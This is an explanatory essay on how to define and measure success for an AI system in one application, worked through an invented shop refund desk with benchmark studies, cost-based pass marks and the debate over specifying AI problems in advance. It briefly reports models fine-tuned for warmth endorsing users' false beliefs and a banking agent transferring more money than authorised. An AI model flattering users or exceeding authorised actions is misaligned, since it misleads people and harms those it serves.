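# Defining success for an AI system in a particular application, and how far it can be done in advance

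## What it means to define success for an AI system in one application

Defining success for an AI system in a particular application means stating what the system has to achieve there, how to measure it, and under what conditions the claim of success holds. An application is one job in one setting, such as reading chest scans in a given hospital or sorting the incoming mail of a tax office. The same model can work well in one application and badly in another, so a claim of success applies only to a particular use of the model. Engineering standards already tie success to specific uses and conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application".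 The same chapter defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure for a given time and under given conditions. In an undated draft on measuring AI, NIST doubted that a single meaningful metric is possible, because the applications, their settings and the properties worth measuring vary so much.

### An invented example: the refund desk

An invented example makes the parts of such a definition easier to see. An online shop receives about a thousand refund requests a week, and six staff answer them. Its policy allows a refund on unused goods within thirty days of delivery, and on goods that arrived damaged. The owner wants an AI system to decide the requests. The system reads the customer's message and the order record, then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the request to staff.

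The owner's *success criterion* is what the system must achieve for her to judge it good enough. It must apply the refund policy as correctly as trained staff do, and it must save staff time. A *performance measure* is a quantity she computes from the system's behaviour or its effects to judge whether it meets the criterion, such as the share of decisions that an experienced employee agrees with after reviewing the case. The *pass mark* is the value of the measure at which she accepts the system, perhaps 97 per cent. Calculation alone cannot set the pass mark, and NIST advises using judgement to choose both the metrics and the exact thresholds. A shop with thin margins and a shop that depends on its reputation could reasonably choose different pass marks.

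The *conditions of use* are the inputs, users, places and circumstances for which the owner makes her claim, such as requests in English for orders under £200 delivered within the country. A result of 97 per cent on those requests is no evidence of how the system would handle a message in Polish about a £900 sofa. The *competence limit* is the point beyond which the system no longer succeeds reliably enough for the application. The owner chooses the conditions of use but has to discover the competence limit. For example, the system might handle late returns well but fail whenever a customer returns three of five items bought at a bundle discount. If the conditions of use include such requests, the owner's claim is false for them, even if the overall result meets the pass mark.

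A *construct* is the property one wants to know about, such as whether a tool saves staff time, as opposed to the number used to measure it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) derives constructs from the questions that people in an organisation already ask. In its example, a publicly owned rail operator is considering an AI recruitment tool, and one of the questions is whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework.

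The shop cannot measure saved time from a log, but it can count the requests that the system closes without staff. This count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of a construct that is hard to observe. The count can rise even when staff save no time. If the system wrongly refuses a hundred customers, the log records a hundred closed requests, but staff spend the following week answering complaints. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a more serious case from health care, in which an algorithm used insurers' costs as a proxy for patients' needs and enrolled too few Black patients.

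### Right or wrong, better or worse

Some software has a success criterion that is easy to state in full. A routine that sorts numbers succeeds if its output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers that went in. Given 3, 1, 2, it should output 1, 2, 3. The output 1, 1, 2 would be in order but wrong, because it lacks the 3. A short program can check both conditions for any input, and the programmer can write that check before writing the routine. The computer scientists Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks called a problem circumscribable when one can completely specify its acceptable behaviours in this way.

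Suppose the refund system also drafts the letter explaining a refusal. There is no single correct letter. One draft may be clear but cold, another kind but so vague that the customer writes again, and a third good enough to send with one sentence cut. Readers can rank the drafts, and they will often agree, but somebody has to decide how good a draft must be to count as acceptable.

The refund desk as a whole lies between these two. Records usually show whether a payment followed the policy, while the quality of the conversation with the customer is a matter of degree. τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, shows what happens when a scoring rule covers only what can be checked against a record. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), its retail half consists of customer-service tasks, such as returns, exchanges and order changes, that the agent must carry out under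 explicit rules, including refund policies. A language model plays the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a program checks whether the shop's database ends in exactly the state the designers specified as correct and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. The agent scores one if both conditions hold and zero otherwise.

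Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 of the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, and asked them after each conversation how it had gone. The participants judged 33 per cent of the automatic passes unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6 per cent of the automatic fails successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality looked almost the same for passes and fails.

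The figures show that "the database is correct" and "the customer thinks it went well" are different criteria, and an owner who cares about both needs a measure for each. They are not enough to conclude that the people were right and the program wrong. Other researchers had already found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and scoring, which may account for some of the disagreement. The participants were also playing a role, with no money of their own at stake, and a customer who talks an agent into a refund that the policy forbids may well call the conversation a success when the shop would not.

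### Three questions that are easily confused

People who disagree about whether success can be defined in advance are often answering different questions. The questions are whether anyone can define success at all, whether anyone can define it before the system runs, and whether the definition stays correct as the application changes.

The shop can define success for the refusal letters even though nobody can write a rule that separates good letters from bad. It can count a letter as a success if an experienced employee would send it unchanged, and measure how often this is true. But if experienced employees still disagree about the same letters after hearing each other's reasons, the shop may have several criteria and no agreed way to choose among them.

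People discover some criteria for success only after they have used the system, but this does not show that success is impossible to put into words. After reading two hundred drafts, the owner may notice that she dislikes letters that apologise for things the shop did not do. She can now state this requirement precisely, but she could not have done so in the month before launch, because it had never occurred to her that a system would write such letters.

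A criterion that is complete and correct at launch can also be wrong a year later. The rule about unused goods within thirty days suits furniture, but if the shop starts to sell fresh food, the same rule yields absurd decisions, although the system works exactly as before. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring, say that measuring a system in use is necessary both to confirm that it operates as expected in real-world scenarios and to track drift and unforeseen outputs. Such monitoring can still miss an outdated criterion, because a dashboard that tracks agreement with the furniture policy will show excellent results even while the shop refuses refunds on spoiled fish.

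The three answers vary independently. For the sorting routine, all three are yes, at least while people want numbers in ascending order. But good criteria written before launch may still have to change later, so proof that criteria change after launch doesn't show that nobody could have written good ones beforehand.

### Why a benchmark score does not answer the shop's question

The owner will probably see benchmark scores before any evidence about refunds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, built to compare systems. A vendor tells her that its model scores 90 per cent on a well-known benchmark, but she wants to know whether the model will decide her refunds well.

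The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Part of the problem is the benchmarks themselves, since a model can pick the correct option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, or may have met the questions during training. But even a sound score can be a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one study that the review cites, models fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A shop might well ask for a warm tone, but a system that agreed with customers who were mistaken about their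 rights would cost it money. Bengio and colleagues add that no testing before release can reveal every way a system might fail.

The evidence in that review dates from before December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. But the limits come largely from the tests, and a multiple-choice exam is no closer to the work of a refund desk when the model taking it is stronger.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a survey in which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models, found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 81 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it agrees with a stored one, and 13 per cent used any human ratings. Exact matching suits outputs like those of the sorting routine but is of little use for refusal letters. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered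 evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

The retail tasks of τ-bench, which involve returns and refund policies, are much closer to the shop's business, but the score still depends on who plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the customers, and the success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues, using the newer GPT-5.2 as the agent, measured a success rate of 63.6 per cent with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. They attribute the gap to simulated customers being too easy to serve. Real customers ask for help with a return and leave the agent to find out the rest, while simulated ones are polite, supply every order number at once, and seldom push back when the agent makes a mistake.

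An average can also be about right when the results that make it up are wrong. For a study with real users, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. But on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with real ones, and on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with real people in 30.8 per cent of attempts. Some of that last difference may be chance, since five failures in five runs do not prove a task impossible.

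Success also depended on who the users were. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the exact figures will not carry over to its successors. The dependence on the mix of users matters more to the shop than the exact figures, because no published average describes its own mix of customers.

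There is a further mismatch, in the kind of quantity. A benchmark score describes a system's outputs, whereas the owner wants to know about a change in her shop. Mondal and Bhardwaj make this explicit by defining the utility of a system as a difference:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of indicators of how well a particular person or group can achieve a particular goal in a given setting and at a given time. Suppose the shop's staff spent 200 hours a week on refunds before the system arrived. They now spend 60 hours a week on the requests it passes to them and 50 on complaints about its decisions, so the system saves 90 hours a week. Leaving out the time spent on complaints would give a saving of 140 hours.

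The "before" also needs to be defined carefully. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow it to be either the situation before the system was introduced or what people could do without the system at the same moment. In the weeks after Christmas, when requests double, the two comparisons would give the shop very different answers. The owner also can't simply ask her staff whether the system helps, because they may misjudge its effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them faster while it slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks.

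Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 documented cases of systems that tested well but were not useful in practice. One hospital warning system for sepsis passed its developer's internal validation, then missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of patients. Because they were looking for failures, their collection cannot show how often systems that test well are also useful in practice.

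Benchmark scores may still help the owner drop weak candidates from a shortlist, but to make the decision she needs an assessment built around her own purpose. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes the same approach in a draft method for assembling tests from an organisation's objectives. Holmes and colleagues would have her separate what she can learn from the system's outputs alone from what she can only observe in use. She can largely judge from outputs whether the system applies the refund policy correctly, by testing it on last year's requests before customers use it. She can find out whether it saves staff time only once the refund desk is using it.

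## From a purpose to measures and pass marks

The owner of the refund desk wants correct refund decisions and less work for her staff. To turn this purpose into an acceptance test, she has to find out what the people affected by the system care about, name the constructs behind their concerns, choose indicators she can observe, set pass marks and state the conditions of use. Her choices at each step can change which system passes.

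### Finding out what people care about

Holmes and colleagues describe a procedure for the early steps, which they call context specification. An organisation collects documents about the work and the system, and lists who decides about the system, who uses it and whom it affects. It interviews these people or runs workshops with them, groups their concerns into constructs, and works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcomes they hope for or fear. The result is a "context brief", which links each concern to a construct and each construct to observable indicators. A language model can summarise policies and suggest topics, but the organisation usually learns about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to people.

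Their rail operator has 1,000 employees and recruits for safety-critical controller posts in 20 regions. The hiring tool ranks applicants, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about them. The question about saved time and rework leads to the construct of productivity. Others ask whether employees will rely on the tool until they lose their skills (over-reliance), whether liability will shift to frontline workers (accountability), and who will gain and who will face new risks (fairness).

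According to the brief, over-reliance could cause harm because recruiters who are short of time accept the top-ranked candidates by default, and the ranking may neglect skill at managing disruptions. Evaluators therefore need to know how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application, and whether anyone records the overrides. They can get this evidence only by observing the tool in use.

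Because the rail operator is hypothetical, the example shows that vague worries can lead to a list of things to observe, but not that the list would help a real organisation make a better decision. The sample brief contains no measurements or pass marks, and Holmes and colleagues leave thresholds and trials in real organisations to future work. They also warn that the procedure needs good internal documents and skilled staff, which many organisations lack. If recruiters want speed while applicants want a careful reading, a brief that records both wishes does not determine how much each should count.

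*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a team skipped this step, based on interviews with four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm. The business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, and the team did not adequately consult the people whose daily work the tool was supposed to support. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. A single case reconstructed from interviews can't prove that consultation would have saved the project, but a pass mark for tagging accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

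### Choosing something to observe

The further an indicator is from its construct, the more evidence is needed to support a claim about that construct. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. At the refund desk, an audit by experienced employees comes close to measuring whether the system applies the policy correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the shop treats customers fairly, because fairness also depends on how the shop treats customers who give up before getting a decision.

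Activity is easy to log, but it doesn't show whether a system achieved the intended result. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, uses the example of a robot washing a cup. Completing the washing motions doesn't show that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Similarly, a message telling a customer that a refund is on its way doesn't show that the money arrived.

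Software offers a way to measure such a gap, because automated tests and human reviewers can judge the same code. The tests run the code and check its behaviour. The reviewers are maintainers, who decide which changes enter a shared project.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the human developers' tests, and passed them 38 per cent of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR's researchers then examined 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged into its project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had an error in its core function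 that the developers' tests had missed.

These submissions still had value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the four that had passed, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task in the sample. The estimate is rough, and both projects have unusually high standards. But an owner might confuse whether she can use the output unchanged with whether it saves work, and the estimate separates these two constructs.

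In the larger comparison, by METR (2026), four actual maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes that addressed 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. METR showed them only AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted those that failed as rejections.

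Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as the ceiling, so that a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would score 50. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with about 35 points lower without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for code that broke something else or failed to fix the problem.

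METR also expressed the difference as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers, although both figures rely on extrapolation. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

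Newer models show a related gap. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested four models, one of them released in July 2026, on 500 coding tasks. The models resolved 82 to 84 per cent of the issues on average, as judged by tests, but broke 43.1 per cent of the applicable written project rules. A broken rule is not always grounds for rejection, since a maintainer can shorten an overlong summary line in seconds. The rules also differ greatly between projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one. A team therefore can't use a general benchmark to find out which rule applies to its own project.

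Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write them to check one particular change. METR found this problem in 1 of 27 issues in a small, non-random sample.

The owner can use both kinds of evidence by running an automatic check of the payment record on every request and auditing a few hundred random decisions to see how often the check gives the wrong result. Measuring time saved requires similar care. In a progress report, METR (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

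### Setting the pass mark

Suppose that two systems, A and B, have each decided the same 1,000 past requests, and that experienced staff have agreed on the right decision for every one. A wrongful refusal costs the shop £80 on average in complaints and lost custom. A wrongful payment costs £20, because the shop can resell many of the returned goods. With r wrongful refusals and p wrongful payments, the cost of errors is:

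cost = 80r + 20p

| System | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 94% | £3,600 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 91% | £2,400 |

System A is more accurate, but its errors cost £1,200 more. A pass mark of 92 per cent accuracy would accept A and reject the cheaper B, because accuracy counts both kinds of error alike. The owner doesn't need exact costs to choose between them. System B makes 30 fewer wrongful refusals and 60 more wrongful payments, so it is cheaper whenever a wrongful refusal costs more than twice as much as a wrongful payment. Estimates of £60 for a wrongful refusal and £25 for a wrongful payment would lead to the same choice.

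Her accountant objects that the £20 figure assumes wrongful payments stay rare. If people learn that the shop refunds almost anything, more of them will ask for refunds they aren't owed. The owner therefore sets a cap of 50 wrongful payments per 1,000 requests. System B makes 80 and system A makes 20, so she now chooses A instead of B.

Keeping to the cap costs the shop the extra £1,200. Choosing A over B prevents 60 wrongful payments but adds 30 wrongful refusals, which cost £2,400. That is worthwhile only if each wrongful payment costs the shop more than £40, including the fraud it encourages. If she doubts that, she should raise the cap.

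She can decide how high to set the pass mark by measuring her staff in the same way. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 per cent of human changes that had already passed review once, so the human developers would have missed a pass mark of 90 per cent. If auditors at the shop agree with 95 per cent of her employees' decisions, she should set a pass mark of 97 per cent only if she means to hold the system to a higher standard than the people it replaces.

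She also has to allow for chance. A system that makes 45 wrongful payments in a test of 1,000 requests is under the cap, but its long-run rate could plausibly be from about 34 to 60 per 1,000. If breaking the cap would be serious, she needs a larger test or a pass mark below the cap.

### Accepting a combination of results

Once there are several measures, a pass mark becomes an *acceptance region*: the set of all combinations of results that the owner would accept. Suppose her staff's own errors cost £4,000 per 1,000 requests, and she wants the system to do no worse. Together with the cap, this gives two conditions:

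80r + 20p ≤ 4,000

p ≤ 50

A system that makes no wrongful payments may make up to 50 wrongful refusals, but one that makes 50 wrongful payments may make only 37. System A lies inside the region, while System B satisfies the cost condition but lies outside because it exceeds the cap.

The cost condition is a weighted sum, so a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. If the owner used it alone, she would accept a system that never refuses anyone wrongly but makes 200 wrongful payments. The cap is a minimum condition, so good results on other measures can't make up for exceeding it. But minimum conditions alone also lead to odd decisions. If the owner allowed up to 50 errors of each kind and set no limit on cost, she would accept a system with 50 of each, whose errors cost £5,000, and reject one with 51 wrongful payments and no wrongful refusals, whose errors cost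 £1,020. A sensible region often needs both kinds of condition, with minimum conditions kept for failures that no good result on another measure could make up for.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated banking tasks, combines the two in its scoring. Graders award weighted points for the parts of a task, but an agent that fails any mandatory requirement scores zero. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored zero for transferring $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also scored zero, for payments that fell $20.47 short of the approved amount. A bank may well want both agents to fail, but a minimum condition cannot show how much worse one breach is than the other.

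Partial credit can change the ranking. On the 25 tasks that agents carried out from a single instruction, Gemini earned a higher average score than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 0.513 against 0.438, but Opus completed more attempts in full, 42.0 per cent against 38.5. Gemini collected partial credit in 28 of its 200 attempts and Opus in 4. The differences in average score and completion rate could be due to chance, so they do not settle which model is better. A bank would still look at the average score if it can use half-finished work, and at the completion rate if it can't.

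### What counts as one success

Even after choosing a measure, the owner has to say what counts as success. This matters for partly completed work, as the same 25 tasks in Bank-World show. Across 800 attempts by four models, the agent reached the right main decision in 72 per cent, also carried out the required actions in 50 per cent, and met every requirement in 42 per cent. Each figure could correctly be called the success rate. At the refund desk, a customer whose refund is correctly approved but never paid would consider that a failure. Success rates usually fall further when evaluators also count faults in how an agent reached its result.

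Retries can move the number more. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives two formulas for estimating what would happen in k attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

chance that all succeed = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A system that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75 per cent. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 96 per cent, and the chance that both succeed is 54 per cent.

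In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each task. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 per cent of its attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.35 per cent of the tasks, and all 20 times on 10.93 per cent. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about two tasks in a million. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on particular tasks. An owner who finds out which kinds of request the model handles consistently could restrict the conditions of use to those.

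Success in at least one attempt is a useful measure if someone can recognise a good attempt before it takes effect, as when a programmer generates five drafts and keeps the one that works. The shop should measure success on first attempts, because the customer gets the first decision. The formulas also assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, but a refund desk that has paid £60 to the wrong person can't undo the payment by trying again.

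An agent may also correct itself partway through a task. *LEAF* (2026), a study of robots that notice and repair their own mistakes, sorts tasks into those completed without error, those completed after a repair within the first attempt, those completed on a second or third attempt, and failures. If these groups made up 50, 15, 20 and 15 per cent of the tasks, the success rate could be 50, 65 or 85 per cent, depending on which groups count as successes. *LEAF*'s main measure is success on the first attempt, including repairs, which would be 65 per cent here.

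Help from people should be measured separately. Suppose a refund system decides 700 of 1,000 requests, gets 679 right, and passes the other 300 to staff, who decide them all correctly. The system got 97 per cent of its own decisions right and correctly decided 68 per cent of all requests without help, while the system and staff together got 98 per cent right. A vendor could quote any of these figures. The cost should also include the help, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes failed attempts, recovery and review in the cost of each success. If the system costs 50p per request and each request passed to staff costs £4, each correct decision costs £1.74, compared with 51p if only the software is counted.

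*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) keeps such accounts for robots that practise a task repeatedly. It compares two rules for handling repeated attempts. The rule based on feasibility had a success rate of 79 per cent and took 2.3 seconds of human time per success, while the rule that limits retries had a success rate of 66 per cent and took 10.4 seconds. The researchers stopped the session clock whenever a person helped, so without a separate record the results would have left out this help. The data cover only 51 minutes of robot time, and most of the human time under the retry limit had causes other than the rule. The figures are therefore more useful for showing why human help should be recorded than for judging which rule is better.

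Time limits have a similar effect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a run as a failure if the robot does not reach the success threshold within a fixed time. With a longer limit, the same robot could have a higher success rate. Leaving out runs that time out can also distort the average completion time. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) counts timeouts against the success rate but excludes them from the completion times. This hardly mattered there because only one run timed out. But if a refund system timed out on the hardest third of its requests, its average completion time would cover only the easier ones.

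### Stating the conditions

The owner can now write the test down. It uses 1,000 of last year's requests, drawn at random from those that meet her conditions of use (in English, for domestic orders under £200). Only the system's first decision on each request counts. If it neither decides a request nor passes it to staff within an hour, that request counts as a failure. The system may pass at most 300 requests to staff and make at most 50 wrongful payments, and its errors may cost at most £4,000. Measuring how much staff time it saves needs a separate trial with its own pass mark. She may want to revise the test after reading some of the system's decisions, as people often do.

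The conditions should also include the mix of requests. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 test requests deserved a refund and 300 did not. System A then wrongly refused 5.7 per cent of the valid requests and wrongly paid 6.7 per cent of the invalid ones, while system B's rates were 1.4 and 26.7 per cent. If these rates stay the same but half of next year's requests are invalid, A's errors will cost about £2,950 per 1,000 requests and B's about £3,240. System A becomes cheaper, even without the cap, when valid requests fall below about 54 per cent of the total. The owner can calculate this threshold before launch and monitor the share of valid requests afterwards.

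## The argument that some problems cannot be specified in advance

The owner of the refund desk can test refund decisions in advance because her policy determines which are correct, but no policy determines what every customer's message means or which replies would be good. Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, argued that nobody can write a complete specification for problems of this kind before building the program, and that AI therefore needs its own way of working. *Artificial Intelligence Review* published the paper in 1987 as *Does AI have a methodology which is different from software engineering?*

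They were arguing against some of the best-known computer scientists of the time. Edsger Dijkstra in 1972 had advised programmers to take on only problems they could fully grasp and to prove their programs correct. Tony Hoare had said in 1981 that an unclear specification is one of the surest signs of a faulty program. On a strict reading of this advice, a shop that cannot specify what makes a reply good should not use a program to write them.

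### Three ways of building a program

Partridge and Wilks attributed the ideal of *Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify* to Dijkstra and Hoare. A programmer building the sorting routine this way would state what the output must look like, prove that a procedure produces such output for every possible list, write the procedure as code, and verify the code. The programmer could then rely on the routine even for lists nobody had tried.

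Few programmers prove their programs correct. According to Partridge and Wilks, everyday software engineering follows a weaker method, *complete specification and testability*, in which the programmer still needs a full specification at the start but then tests the program on examples. This works only if the result of every run is definitely correct or incorrect. A payroll program meets this condition because a clerk can work out to the penny what each payslip should say.

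The *Run-Understand-Debug-Edit* method starts without a complete specification. The programmer runs a rough version, works out why it behaves as it does, corrects its faults, changes it and runs it again, learning what the problem is along the way. Partridge and Wilks called this the classic method of AI and admitted that it was still a form of hacking. To turn it into a discipline, they wanted techniques for inferring from a program's behaviour how its design should change, for adding to a program without making it more disordered, and for checking that it had no major inadequacies. They conceded that a version that produced reliable software was "not close at hand".

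They also considered a compromise in which a team builds a quick prototype, learns from it, and then writes the full specification, but they thought a single round of exploration was unlikely to be enough.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from what the two conventional methods require. Both need a circumscribable problem, and Partridge and Wilks gave this a mathematical meaning: the acceptable behaviours must form a *decidable set*. A set A is decidable if a program can take any candidate x and, after a finite number of steps, compute

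f(x) = 1 if x belongs to A, and 0 if it does not

The even numbers are decidable because a program can check whether any number is even by looking at its last digit. Being able to list a set's members one after another does not make the set decidable. If a program prints acceptable replies forever and a particular reply has not appeared after a year, nobody can tell whether that reply is unacceptable or has not come up yet.

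The next premise is that the meaningful sentences of a language such as English do not form a decidable set. Partridge and Wilks claimed that people will come up with meaningful utterances that fall outside any description of the set. They thought anyone could do this on request, as part of everyday life. If they are right, neither of the methods that need a complete specification can work for understanding language.

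Partridge and Wilks believed that some problems cannot be circumscribed even in principle, so they rejected the hope that research would eventually supply the missing specifications. They left open whether programmers should avoid such problems, but proposed replacing *correctness* with *adequacy*. A sentence in a given context tends to have several more or less adequate meanings, so they thought it misguided to insist on one correct meaning. In their view, programmers should look for an adequate program and reach it by repeatedly running and editing it.

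They also noted that there were no striking examples of AI programs that people trusted because somebody had proved them correct. Programmers have since proved substantial software correct, including compilers and operating-system kernels. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so better methods of proof do not help someone who cannot write the specification.

The claim that useful software is possible without a complete specification has held up well. Nobody gave today's language models a specification of meaningful English, yet they answer messages whose wording no one foresaw. Their developers run and change them repeatedly but often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, so the "understand" step of the method is largely missing.

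### Does language escape every specification?

Partridge and Wilks based their premise about language on Wilks's 1971 paper "Decidability and Natural Language", reprinted in Wilks (2007), *Words and Intelligence I*. The linguist Noam Chomsky had given "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical but nonsensical sentence. Wilks replied that a speaker can make it meaningful by putting it into a story, perhaps about the brain's activity during sleep, in which "green" means new or untried. Wilks thought that, without a story, it is no less meaningful than "I found I hadn't got a jack", which could be about a card game or a broken-down car. He suggested that an utterance is meaningful if people can decide which of its possible interpretations it has. By this test, "It's the wrong one" is meaningful at the refund desk only when the order record is on the screen.

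Wilks also asked how anyone could tell that a specification was complete. In elementary logic, people can see that "if p then p" is true before they learn any method for testing formulas, so they can check the method against what they already know. Wilks found no such prior agreement about which sentences are grammatical. Haskell Curry thought Chomsky's example grammatical, Roman Jakobson thought it grammatical but false, Paul Ziff thought it ungrammatical but not nonsensical, and Hilary Putnam thought it at least ungrammatical and certainly not false. A team checking its specification of good replies against expert opinion would have the same problem if its experts disagreed this much.

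All this makes it plausible that nobody can write the specification, but it does not show that the set of potentially meaningful strings is undecidable in the mathematical sense. If the right story could make any string of words meaningful, the set would contain every string. A program that always answered yes would then decide membership correctly, though it would be useless.

Suppose instead that the shop fixes the context and asks only whether a reply of at most 2,000 characters is acceptable for one particular message. The set of acceptable replies is then finite and therefore decidable, because a table could hold the verdict on every possible reply. With 100 characters to choose from, the table would have more than 10^4000 entries. In practice, nobody could fill it in, and some of the verdicts might change in the meantime.

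The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already moved the question from what is possible in principle to what is practicable. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists features of a well-structured problem, beginning with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. The steps must also require only a practicable amount of computation. In chess, the best move has an exact definition, but no program can search far enough to apply it, so programs choose moves by an approximate score. The score is a proxy, so the move that maximises it may not win the game.

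Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. People give problems their structure as they prepare to solve them. An architect designing an original house has no definite test for a good design. The client has mentioned a budget and a number of rooms, but most of the requirements come up later. When the architect turns to the heating, for example, they consider how cold the winters are and the requirement that the house stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, which give the heating problem a clear test. Simon called such work "well structured in the small", though the design problem as a whole is ill structured.

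Simon also wrote that, in this process, a late decision can undo a requirement that an earlier version of the design satisfied, and the architect may not notice. Other requirements never come to mind. Organisations that design something as complex as a warship reduce the risk by consulting specialists in guns, engines and signalling in turn, and by holding conferences to settle conflicts between their demands.

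The refund desk likewise combines payments, which have an exact test, with letters, which have none. Asking whether each requirement is circumscribable is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole application is. An owner who declared the whole desk impossible to specify would give up exact checks on the payments.

### Is AI different from other software?

Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems needed new kinds of method, whereas Partridge and Wilks wanted a separate methodology for AI. Some of the strongest criticism of a separate methodology came from software engineering. Steve Easterbrook discussed a later textbook, in which Partridge made much the same case, in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* (Easterbrook and Krause, 1992, *Book reviews*).

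Easterbrook first objected that Partridge confused science with engineering. A program written for a doctoral thesis may exist only to show that an idea is feasible, so it can succeed without being fit for anyone to use. Easterbrook also objected that software engineers do not refuse problems that lack a formal specification, and cited Lehman's 1980 classification of programs. For an S-type program, such as the sorting routine, the specification alone determines what is correct. People judge a P-type program by whether it solves a stated problem. An E-type program does a job in the real world, and people judge it by how acceptable and valuable it is and how satisfied they are with it. Easterbrook argued that large systems, with or without AI, are nearly always E-type, so correctness doesn't apply to them.

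For such systems, Easterbrook wanted developers to state their requirements explicitly and precisely, and to update them as their understanding of the problem changes. The owner's rule against apologising for things the shop did not do, for example, is precise enough to test letters against, although she thought of it only after reading drafts.

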